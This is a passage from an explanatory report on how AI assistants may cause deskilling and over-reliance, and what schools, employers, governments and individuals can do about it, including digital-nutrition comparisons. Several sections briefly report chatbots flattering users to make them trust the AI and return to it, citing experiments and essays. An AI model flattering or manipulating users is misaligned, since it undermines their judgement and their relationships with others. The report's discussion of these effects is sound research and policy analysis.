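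A more thorough approach would be for companies to train their models with rewards for encouraging users to think as well as for being helpful. This would be difficult because companies would need a way to measure whether a conversation had made someone think.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose that assistants encourage people to disengage. A "soft" version would suggest a break when it detected over-reliance or when the user reached a time limit. A "hard" version would stop responding. They point out that free plans already cut people off after a certain amount of use, but for financial reasons.

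Chalkidis and Søgaard say that researchers still need to test these ideas. In their three examples, a model produced more questions when instructed to, but the examples don't show that anyone thinks better as a result. A question about what is in the fridge may lead to a better recipe without requiring much judgement from the user. Time limits have the further problem of treating all use alike. A student who has spent an hour asking for explanations would lose access before one who copied ten answers in five minutes. The failure of Maier and colleagues' points also suggests that reducing use isn't a good target. Limits make more sense for compulsive use, which is Chalkidis and Søgaard's other concern.

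One objection to assistants that ask questions before helping is that many users will switch to one that answers immediately, particularly when they are in a hurry. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that companies have little commercial reason to slow their products down or send users away.

This objection is strong against assistants that refuse to answer or that question every user, but weaker against small changes to the default. Maier and colleagues' assistant offered guidance first and gave the full answer to anyone who asked for it, and most people with ordinary access never asked. They also cite research in which people offloaded less when it took slightly more effort. But the participants in their own study were there to practise fractions and knew that a test was coming. Someone with a tax return to finish just wants it done, and Maier and colleagues agree that an assistant should then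 provide a complete answer. An assistant would therefore have to infer or ask whether its user wants to learn.

Liu and colleagues doubt that this kind of change goes far enough. They call user-facing fixes, including time limits and assistants that teach by asking questions, "band-aids" that might help slightly. The temptation to offload would remain, because an AI that can do the work is always available. They want developers to design assistants more like good mentors, who care about what a student will be able to do next year and sometimes decline to help.

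They are probably right that no prompt or habit will remove the temptation, but their alternative is even less tested than the fixes they criticise. Their experiments used only an AI that gave complete answers on demand, and they say it is an open question whether an assistant that asks questions could avoid the harm. A mentor can also refuse to help because the student respects them and has few others to ask, whereas someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds.

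## What can schools, employers and governments do?

A student who asks AI only for hints may hand in worse homework than classmates who copy its answers, and a doctor whose hospital leaves AI on all day gets no practice working without it. Neither can do much about this alone, but schools and employers can, because they decide what counts towards a grade and how people do their jobs.

### Recommendations for schools

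In their March 2026 report, Lodge and Loble treat the problem as more about teaching than technology. They want teachers to show students which lower-order tasks they can safely hand over to AI, to build in prompts that make students stop and check what they understand, and to teach critical thinking within each subject. They also want teachers to have a say in choosing and shaping AI tools, and they urge faster adoption of Australia's draft design standards for educational AI.

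Evidence for explicit teaching includes a 2025 study of 240 students by Hong and colleagues. Students who learned to use AI for grammar and brainstorming but do the analysis themselves improved more in critical thinking than the control groups. However, the researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random. The evidence on prompts shown to students is mixed. Darvishi and colleagues found that adding prompts wasn't enough, because students relied on the AI anyway. Lodge and Loble point out that students couldn't skip the prompts that did work.

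In its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, the OECD (2026) similarly advises that students should still acquire and demonstrate basic knowledge and skills without general-purpose AI, and should use AI only in lessons that a teacher has designed for a particular purpose. In a summary for governments, the OECD (2026) suggests that students learn first without generative AI, then with AI tools made for education, and then with general-purpose chatbots.

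That order makes sense if calculators did little harm because pupils kept practising arithmetic. But the OECD acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from very short interventions, which can't show whether years of AI-free schooling leave students better off. Its editorial also overstates the harm found in the Turkish mathematics trial. It describes both versions of the AI and then reports that students did 17% worse once they lost access, although only those who had used the plain chatbot did worse.

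The two reports differ over "AI literacy", which means teaching students how AI works and where it fails. Lodge and Loble think it is useful but won't solve offloading, and worry that it will take money away from supporting teachers. The OECD is keener, and notes that studies in which general-purpose chatbots helped students learn also included some teaching about AI, though this doesn't show that the teaching caused the benefit. Lodge and Loble make the better argument about spotting mistakes. A student may know that chatbots make things up and still miss an invented cause of the First World War, because noticing it requires knowing some history.

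Lodge and Loble suggest that the safest approach may be to give AI to teachers instead of students. They cite a trial in which Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors as they teach, raised students' pass rates, especially for students whose tutors were inexperienced or poorly rated. But Lodge and Loble are too quick to dismiss favourable studies of students' own AI use as measuring only short-term, assisted performance. Contractor and Reyes found a small average benefit even on tests that students took without AI.

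Teachers can also lose skills. In an English trial with 259 teachers, those who received guidance on using AI spent 31% less time planning lessons, with no loss of quality. But the OECD warns that teachers who hand over too much of this work may stop developing professionally.

Unequal access is a concern in both reports. Lodge and Loble expect unstructured AI use to widen the gap between strong and weak students, because strong students know enough to use it well. The OECD wants governments to provide devices, internet connections and training for everyone. But these recommendations depend mostly on experienced teachers, who are harder to supply than devices. Lodge and Loble admit that their proposals won't be easy to carry out in schools already under strain.

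### Exams without AI

Supervised exams are the simplest way to find out what students can do alone. The University of Sydney, for example, separates "secure" assessments, which students take under supervision, from "open" ones in which they may use AI.

Coursework is no longer a good way to assess individual students. The OECD describes an AI teaching assistant called JeepyTA, whose feedback raised the share of students getting top grades for their essays from about 64% to 95%. The essays may well have been better, but a teacher can't learn much about individual students from a grade that nearly everyone gets.

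Kosar and colleagues (2024) redesigned a computer science course. They changed the homework so that a chatbot couldn't complete it directly, had students defend their code orally during lab sessions, and made the mid-term a pen-and-paper exam about concepts. According to the OECD, students with and without access to AI then learned about equally well. We can't tell from this whether the redesign was responsible, because AI might have made no difference in the old course either. The new homework has probably become outdated fastest, since models can now do many tasks that chatbots couldn't do in 2024.

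The main objection to oral exams is the time they take. A teacher who examines 200 students for 15 minutes each needs 50 hours. It helps to hold the exams during existing lab sessions or to question only 40 students chosen at random, which takes 10 hours and still gives everyone a reason to understand what they hand in. Oral exams may also disadvantage students who are nervous or working in a second language, so basing a whole grade on them would be risky.

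Banning AI from exams doesn't guarantee that students will practise without it. The Turkish students took an unaided exam after every practice session, yet those with the plain chatbot still asked it for answers. Short unaided quizzes early in a course might help more than a final exam, because students would find out what they hadn't learned in time to change how they studied.

AI-free stages are also harder to enforce than phone bans. A school can lock phones in pouches, but it can't see whether a student used AI to write an essay at home. In practice, an AI-free stage means doing more of the writing and problem-solving in class, which leaves less time for teaching.

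### National AI programmes

Some governments are introducing AI into schools. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in 2025, has given all teachers access to general-purpose AI tools. It also plans to give upper-secondary students free chatbots that are based on principles from education research and use only Estonian. Greece is piloting ChatGPT Edu in selected upper-secondary schools through a partnership with OpenAI. South Korea has licensed AI tutors that adapt exercises to each student and show teachers what the student seems to have misunderstood.

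The OECD describes these programmes but does not report what students can do without AI. Estonia's programme may be hard to evaluate, because if every school gets the chatbots at once, there will be no schools without them to compare. Greece could compare its pilot schools with others, though the schools it selected may not be typical. A government could avoid both problems by choosing at random which schools start a year early. This would cost little beyond the testing, and the schools that waited would still get the tools.

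England and the Netherlands are helping to shape the AI tools themselves. England's education department has assembled curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil work for developers to train models on, and has set safety expectations for their products. A Dutch national laboratory brings schools, researchers and companies together to design tools. One prototype described by the OECD lets teachers monitor students' conversations with a chatbot and choose how often it makes things up, depending on how much checking they want students to do. Some teachers worried that it would add to their workload.

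### Keeping skills at work

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. US rules generally require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Captains must also pass regular proficiency checks, often in a simulator, where an examiner can stage an engine failure. In 2013, after an analysis found an increase in manual flying errors, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when appropriate.

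For AI, simulator checks are probably a better model than landing counts, because a routine landing barely tests the skills that had declined most in Casner's study of pilots, such as working out what has failed.

Medicine has similar rules. Radiologists in the United States who read mammograms must read at least 960 every two years. But they could use AI for all of them and still meet the requirement, so a hospital that wanted to preserve unaided skill would have to count unaided readings separately.

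Having doctors practise without AI could mean that they miss polyps in some patients. Suppose a clinic switched off its AI for 50 of the 500 colonoscopies a doctor does each year. In the Norwegian study, the share of colonoscopies in which less experienced doctors found a polyp was between 3 and 8 percentage points lower without AI. At that rate, each doctor would miss polyps in about two to four extra patients a year. The experienced doctors found no fewer polyps without AI, so the same practice might not harm their patients.

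Doctors can also practise on recordings. In PERFORMS, a scheme in Britain's breast-screening programme, staff read test mammograms and compare their answers with expert readings. This puts no patients at risk and gives more reliable results than a few real cases. A doctor who normally finds adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies could easily find them in anywhere from 16% to 40% of a set of 50 by chance. An employer who relied on so few cases could miss a decline as large as the one reported in Poland, or see one that hadn't happened.

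It is unclear how much unaided practice people need. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, which wasn't enough if they did lose skill. The Japanese doctors also kept practising without AI and showed no decline. Employers who set a quota now would be guessing. It would make sense to start with periodic checks and add practice where scores fall.

Trainees need more protection than experts because they have not yet built the skill. General surgeons in the United States must perform at least 850 major operations before they finish training. A hospital could similarly have trainees make a share of diagnoses before they see the AI's list of possible causes. The trainee would practise thinking of causes unprompted and still get the AI's help with the patient.

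Employers may object that this makes juniors slower. The slowdown may sometimes be small, since AI didn't save Shen and Tamkin's programmers a significant amount of time, but they used GPT-4o, and current models would probably save more. A harder problem is that an employer can pay to train a junior who then takes the skill to a competitor. Professional bodies can reduce this problem by requiring the same training everywhere, as they do for surgeons, but most office jobs have no such body.

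### Laws about dependence on AI

Several new laws address emotional dependence on chatbots rather than cognitive offloading. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that California will limit how long minors can use chatbots, require chatbots to include mental-health resources, and make companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law, which OpenAI supported, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

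New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, flatter a child or encourage secrecy. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, objected that several categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law hard to enforce.

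Neither law, as reported, would stop a chatbot from writing a pupil's essay, provided it did so without flattery and within any time limit.

According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, the European Union's AI Act promotes AI literacy and bans intentional subliminal techniques, but doesn't directly address deskilling or addiction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing even the Act's requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard call recent Chinese measures the exception, but the provisions they list (assessments of mental risk, limits on usage time and "reality" reminders) also seem to be more about mental health than skill.

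Official guidance for schools addresses the subject more directly. Besides the OECD's advice, 2025 guidelines from China's education ministry bar primary-school pupils from using open-ended AI text generators on their own.

### Should chatbots have an age limit?

Australia bans children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms but hasn't extended the ban to chatbots. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. The lower house had amended the bill to require online services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. The amendment doesn't prohibit children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules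 with new AI chatbot restrictions*. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'* reported that some critics still called the government's plans "Orwellian" censorship.

The social media ban has also shown how hard age limits are to enforce. In June 2026, the Australian government said it would double the maximum penalties and let the regulator demand evidence of how platforms keep under-16s out, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*. An age limit on chatbots would be even harder to enforce, because search engines, word processors and homework sites now include them.

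American states have considered stricter rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot-safety bills and complains that many copy age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy. Ambrose, who works for a technology-policy think tank, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. New York's law requires chatbots to verify users' ages, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). For these checks to be reliable, adults must prove their age too, and they may have to hand over personal information to do so.

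The evidence on learning doesn't support a general age ban on chatbots, though there may be good reasons to restrict companion chatbots. Students in Sierra Leone and Nigeria learned more when they used AI under a teacher's guidance, and a ban could stop lessons like theirs as well as stopping students from copying answers. It would also do nothing for adults, including the doctors and programmers whose professions are worried about their skills.

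### How little attention AI developers pay to deskilling

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that governments need to act because the AI industry has overlooked the problem. They searched technical documents published between 2022 and 2025 by seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The developers discussed discrimination and harmful content from the beginning, and later gave more attention to cyber-attacks and weapons, but they wrote very little about deskilling and addiction.

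A search of leading AI conferences found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only 10 were about cognitive or mental health.

These counts are rough. The search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could easily have missed a paper about whether students learn less with AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard couldn't check thousands of results by hand and claim only to show general trends. They also searched conferences that mostly publish work on building AI, while much of the research on skills appears elsewhere. Lee and colleagues, for example, presented their survey of knowledge workers at a conference on human-computer interaction. The search is good evidence of the priorities of people who build AI, but it doesn't show how much is known about AI's effects on skills.

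One of their explanations is that some harms are easier to detect. A reviewer can recognise a hateful sentence by reading it, but can't tell from a good answer to a homework question whether the student learned anything. Companies also have stronger legal reasons to prevent discrimination than to protect users' skills, and academic researchers tend to follow the industry's lead.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose information campaigns to counter hype about AI and warn people against relying on it too much. These would be fairly cheap but may not change much on their own. The prompts in Darvishi's study reached students while they were working and still failed, so a general campaign could easily do worse. It might also repeat unsupported claims, such as that ChatGPT damages the brain.

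They also want regulation, since companies have little commercial reason to act voluntarily. Deciding what to require is difficult, because even hints have had mixed results in trials with students.

A less risky option for governments is to set conditions when they buy AI for schools. The OECD says schools should adopt educational AI tools only after someone has evaluated whether they improve learning or teaching. Ministries could require this evaluation before they buy a tool, and require it to include tests that students take without the tool. Small developers might struggle to pay for a trial, and companies may replace a model before its trial ends. But the move from ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4 seems to have made little difference to learning, so results from an older model could still be useful if students work with the newer one in the same way.

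## Should people treat digital tools as they treat food?

Schools, employers and governments can set rules for some uses of digital tools, but most use is up to the individual. Advice about it often borrows words from food, such as "junk" content and "binge" watching. Supporters of "digital nutrition" argue that people should choose digital activities by quality and purpose, as they choose food, and not only by time spent.

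### From digital detox to digital diets

Jocelyn Brewer, a psychologist in Sydney, created Digital Nutrition in 2013, according to Women's Agenda. She was reacting to the "digital detox", in which people give up their devices for a few days. In *Digital Nutrition and #VirtualVitamins*, an article for the Family Online Safety Institute, she writes that she disliked the idea that technology was toxic, which reminded her of fad diets. She compares measuring screen time to counting calories while ignoring vitamins. Her "virtual vitamins" include vitamin C for creativity, and she treats dopamine as a kind of added sugar. She also has students write nutrition labels for apps and games.

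In another piece for FOSI, Brewer imagines two 15-year-old girls who each scroll through Instagram for 45 minutes. One is on the bus home after a day of sport, and the other is awake at 2 a.m. with an assignment to finish. A screen-time limit would treat them the same.

In 2018, Michael Phillips Moskowitz, who used to work at eBay, and Hans Ringertz, a radiologist and former chairman of the Nobel Assembly, gave the term a more ambitious meaning. In a two-part definition quoted by the writer Arango, they proposed that people should consume content made to relieve distress or help them flourish, and should choose it with better information about what it contains and how it affects them. They expected digital content to carry labels like those on food. In an article reprinted as SBS's *Digital diet*, Moskowitz suggested symbols such as hearts and suns to show whether a page energised or soothed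 its readers, without grading it as good or bad. His company, AeBeZe Labs, also drew up a "table of elements" for digital content, described in *Digital nutrition* (Safian-Demers, 2020).

Amy Orben, the Cambridge psychologist, uses the comparison more cautiously. In *Digital diet* (Orben, 2021), she argues that harm to children doesn't begin at any one amount of screen time, though researchers had spent years looking for one. She compares social media to carbohydrates. The effect of 20 grams of carbohydrate on well-being depends on whether they come from cake or potatoes, how often the person eats them and whether the person has diabetes. She wants researchers to ask similar questions about technology, including what people use it for and which other technologies they use alongside it. But she calls the diet a metaphor and warns that relying on it alone could hide important differences.

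Kaitlyn Regehr of University College London turned the idea into advice for families. *Digital Nutrition* (Regehr, Shaughnessy and Smales, 2025) describes workshops in which 121 children over 13, from eight British schools, divided a plate into the shares of screen activity they thought healthy. The team then built a pyramid like the ones once used for food, as Regehr explains in *Teach Kids Digital Nutrition* (Maclean's). Education is at the base, followed by creativity, communication, participation (which includes gaming) and, at the top, passive scrolling. In guidance for England's children's commissioner, Regehr recommends that people keep a diary for a couple of days, recording what they opened their phone to do, where they ended up, how long it took and how they felt afterwards. If they don't like what they find, they try to move towards activities nearer the base.

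The workshops collected children's opinions about healthy use. They can't show whether the pyramid changes anyone's habits.

### Moderation or abstinence?

Brewer and Cal Newport both call some digital products junk food, but they disagree about how much people should limit them. In Quartz's *Digital detoxing is the tech equivalent of a juice cleanse*, Brewer writes that a little junk does little harm in the long run and that talk of restriction shames people. Newport thinks adults should largely eliminate social media.

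In a June 2024 essay, Newport ranks media by how processed they are. He compares books and articles to whole foods, and television, radio and podcasts to moderately processed foods like white bread. He considers social media ultra-processed because platforms recombine a vast stock of posts and videos into feeds that are hard to resist, much as food companies turn corn and soy into ultra-processed foods. He argues that avoiding TikTok shouldn't seem radical, since nobody calls a person who avoids Doritos "anti-food".

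Brewer's argument that diets fail works better for food than for social media. Everyone has to eat, so a person on a strict diet faces temptation at every meal, but people can live without TikTok. Newport also wants people to give up certain products for good, which is different from a detox, where they give up all their devices for a weekend.

Brewer has a stronger argument about what people would lose by disconnecting. Parents may need their phones to accept an extra shift at work or arrange lifts for their children, and many young people organise their social lives online. One of Newport's readers described a sister-in-law who missed 150 messages during an hour's walk.

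The better advice probably depends on the person. Someone who can look at Instagram for ten minutes and stop has little reason to quit, but someone who always stays for two hours may find quitting easier than moderation.

### Has anyone applied the idea to AI?

A few writers have applied the food comparison to AI assistants, but no significant movement has formed around the idea. Newport himself doesn't call AI junk food. He wants workplaces to adopt it where it makes people smarter and to stop making vague demands to "use AI".

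McClelland (2026), a retired sociologist at Grinnell College, takes the comparison with food furthest in *AI is an Ultra-Processed Communication Product*. McClelland points out that large companies make chatbots by opaque processes from ingredients their users don't know, and "sweeten" some of them with flattery to make them habit-forming. Hagens (2026), in *Ultra-Processed Information*, is more concerned about cheap, confident AI-written text, which he thinks will leave readers full but undernourished. He also expects companies to sell an AI that suppresses people's appetite for AI content, just as drug companies now sell appetite suppressants to people who eat too much processed food. Both works are essays, and neither writer tested the idea.

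The comparison fits flattery fairly well. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, but they trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. Like junk food, the flattery made people want more of something that wasn't good for them. However, the experiments measured how people treated others rather than how well they could think.

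The food comparison fits cognitive offloading much less well. Regehr puts Khanmigo, an AI tutor, at the base of her pyramid with other educational tools. A pupil who has a chatbot write a history essay is also using it for schoolwork, so a family following the pyramid could count time spent on the essay as the healthiest kind of screen time.

### Does the comparison with food hold up?

Scientists could agree on nutrients partly because people became ill without them. Sailors who went without vitamin C got scurvy, and citrus fruit cured it. Nobody has identified an illness caused by too little online creativity. A laboratory can also measure the sugar in a biscuit without knowing who will eat it, whereas Moskowitz's symbols describe readers' reactions, and a page that soothes one reader may bore or upset another. Arango similarly argues that information is too personal and too dependent on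 context for detailed universal guidelines.

There is no agreed dose either. Minutes are easy to count, but as Orben points out, an extra hour of gaming means something different to a teenager who usually plays for 30 minutes than to one who plays for eight hours. For offloading, the relevant quantity is how much of the work a person hands over. Maier and colleagues came close to measuring this in their fractions experiment by counting requests for complete answers. It would be much harder to measure for someone who writes a report with AI, accepting some of its ideas, rejecting others and rewriting the rest.

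The harms of a bad diet are also better established. In a 2019 trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues, 20 adults living in a research hospital could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 calories a day more during two weeks on ultra-processed food than during two weeks on unprocessed food, although the researchers had matched the meals for sugar, fat and fibre. The best evidence on AI shows only that people who let it do their practice can learn less of the skill they were practising.

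Claims about broader harm often rest on correlations. MDLinx's *Are social media feeds the new ultraprocessed foods?* tells doctors that short videos reduce attention and self-control, and that regular viewers do worse on both. But people who already have trouble concentrating may watch more short videos.

Even food scientists disagree about the category "ultra-processed". It comes from a classification that Brazilian researchers introduced in 2009, and it includes fizzy drinks and crisps but also many wholegrain breads and plant-based meats. Critics argue that these foods have too little in common to be judged as a group. One of Newport's readers made the same objection about media, comparing processing to editing, which can improve a piece of writing or ruin it. Another suggested the term "hyperpalatable", which would include a book of conspiracy theories but not a long video about an academic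 theory.

"Hyperpalatable" is the better category for social media because it describes how hard something is to resist, but it doesn't identify the harmful uses of AI. A chatbot produces hints and finished answers by the same process, though only a hint leaves the student something to practise. The temptation also differs, because a student who copies an answer usually wants to be finished, while people who binge on videos want more.

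### Eating or exercising?

Offloading differs from diet because it is about what people stop doing, not what they take in. An accurate, well-sourced answer would count as excellent food by any of these standards, but a student who copied it would still miss the practice of working it out. McClelland's most useful comparison is with cooking, because people who never do the tedious parts don't become good cooks.

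Exercise is therefore a closer comparison. In *How Do I Build “Cognitive Fitness”?*, Newport compares the daily routine he recommends to exercise, although he compares social media to food.

*The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* develops the exercise comparison in most detail. It argues that physical fitness declined in three steps. Machines replaced physical effort, people rebuilt their surroundings around the machines, and the effort saved encouraged people to use machines more. Cars, for example, led to suburbs and longer commutes. The share of US workers who walked to work fell from about 10% in 1960 to 3% in 2009. The paper suggests that AI is going the same way, because companies now build assistants into email and documents, and people must make a deliberate effort to work without them.

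This seems plausible for particular skills, but the comparison is weaker for general mental capacity, which training barely changes. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) cite a review concluding that any limited changes from cognitive training seem to come mainly from using existing mental resources more efficiently rather than gaining more. But they note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, so they leave open whether years of offloading, especially in early childhood, could modestly weaken them.

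*The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* goes further and predicts that heavy offloading could cause lasting atrophy in the brain. It relies partly on animal experiments in which new brain cells survived only if the animals went on to learn something difficult. The paper acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of such atrophy in people who use AI. Even if human brains work the same way, someone who uses AI to write emails may still be learning something difficult elsewhere, such as the piano.

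The paper also describes offloading mental work as more worrying than offloading physical work, because weakened reasoning may make a person worse at noticing the problem, while weak arms don't stop someone from judging whether they need exercise.

### What could labels and guidelines achieve?

Brewer and Moskowitz both want labels for digital products. Evidence from food suggests that labels have a modest effect on what people consume and sometimes a larger one on what companies sell. A 2019 meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues found that food labels reduced calorie intake by about 7% and that manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in products by about 64%, though only a handful of studies had measured the change in trans fat.

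Since 2016, Chile has required black warning labels on packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Taillie and colleagues (2020) found that purchases of drinks that qualified for a warning fell by about 24%. Chile restricted advertising and sales in schools at the same time, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. A later study by the same group found that the total calories households bought fell by only about 3.5%, partly because people bought more of other products.

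If a label reduced requests for complete answers by 7%, someone who made 100 a month would still make 93. The feedback in Maier and colleagues' experiment cut such requests by more than a quarter, but it described what each person had just done, whereas a label gives everyone the same message. The comparison is rough, because doing fractions in one online session is very different from buying food every week.

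In 2024, Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, called for tobacco-style warnings on social media. A similar warning on chatbots would be hard to word accurately. Smoking harms everyone who does it, but students in some trials learned more with AI. A warning that "AI may weaken your thinking" would discourage those students without specifying which uses other people should avoid.

A more useful label would report something specific that an independent tester could check, such as how often an assistant gives a full solution when a student asks for help, or how students who practised with it did on a later test taken without it. Companies might then change their products to improve their figures, as food manufacturers did with trans fat. They might also improve the figures without helping anyone, for example by adding a pointless question before every answer.

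Arango asks who would write the labels, and for what purpose. This objection is serious for labels on content, because a government that marked some articles as wholesome would be judging speech. It is less serious for labels that describe how a product works, such as whether it plays the next video automatically.

Dietary guidelines seem to work better when institutions have to follow them. The US government has published guidelines since 1980, but the average American's diet scores only about 58 out of 100 on the government's own index of healthy eating. School lunches also scored about 58 in the 2009–10 school year. Five years later, after Congress had ordered stricter standards, they scored about 82. The lunch scores measure the food schools served, and pupils presumably didn't eat all of it. Still, the improvement suggests that guidance about AI would achieve more if schools used it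 to decide which tools to buy and when pupils should work without them than if teachers only displayed it as a food-pyramid-style chart in the classroom.

### Who is responsible?

Critics of the food comparison say it blames people for using products the way companies designed them to be used. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* similarly says that campaigns urging people to be more active had limited effects on the population, while changes to their surroundings, such as Amsterdam's cycle paths, did more. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* adds that people often rely on simple cues to decide how to act, and that the design of digital systems increasingly determines which cues they see. Hagens also expects companies to engineer AI content to be addictive, yet his main remedy is for readers to ask whether each item is true, relevant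 and useful, which few people will do for everything on their phone.

Regehr and colleagues reject the idea that digital harm is an individual problem. In their slides for teachers, they point out that governments regulate almost everything else people consume, including food, cars and medicine, and Regehr calls regulation the ultimate goal. Teaching children how feeds work is compatible with regulation, and might make them more likely to demand better products when they grow up. But governments may adopt the lessons because they are cheap, and never introduce the regulation.

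Advice based on food can also favour people with money. Healthy food is often expensive, and the reader who told Newport about the 150 messages also objected that many Americans can't simply choose not to buy the Oreos. Orben suggests that something similar may happen with technology. Poorer families first suffer from too little access, but once nearly everyone is online, they may suffer more of the harms. With AI, richer pupils could get human tutors or carefully designed software while others rely on free chatbots that hand out answers. But a free chatbot that explains things well could help a pupil whose parents can't afford a tutor, so telling poorer families to avoid AI might widen the gap.

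Poverty can also distort the evidence. According to *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, links between technology and thinking often weaken once researchers account for socioeconomic status, which can affect both. A campaign that blamed screens for poorer children's low scores might therefore be both unkind and wrong about the cause.

The language of junk food easily becomes moralising. Newport would reply that people can call a product junk without insulting those who use it, and that they already do this with crisps. But Brewer is right to worry about shame, particularly with AI. Students who feel ashamed of using a chatbot are likely to hide it, so their teachers can't show them how to use it better. A dyslexic employee who relies on AI to write emails shouldn't have to defend this to colleagues.

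Social norms can still do what individual willpower can't, especially while laws are slow. A teenager who ignores a group chat every evening may lose touch with friends, but if the whole group agrees not to message during homework, nobody misses anything. Newport similarly wants workplaces to keep phones and laptops out of meetings. A team could also agree that nobody will submit AI-written work they can't explain, so that people who check their work wouldn't look slow compared with those who don't.

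Newport compares the change he wants to the shift in attitudes to smoking, diet and exercise over several decades. The College Fix's *TikTok’s like Twinkies* notes that regulations changed along with those attitudes, so the comparison is a reason to pursue norms and laws together.

Norms also need less evidence than laws, because a group can easily drop a norm that turns out to be useless. The evidence is strong enough to support a norm that people who want to learn a skill should do the practice themselves, but not one that treats all AI use as junk food.
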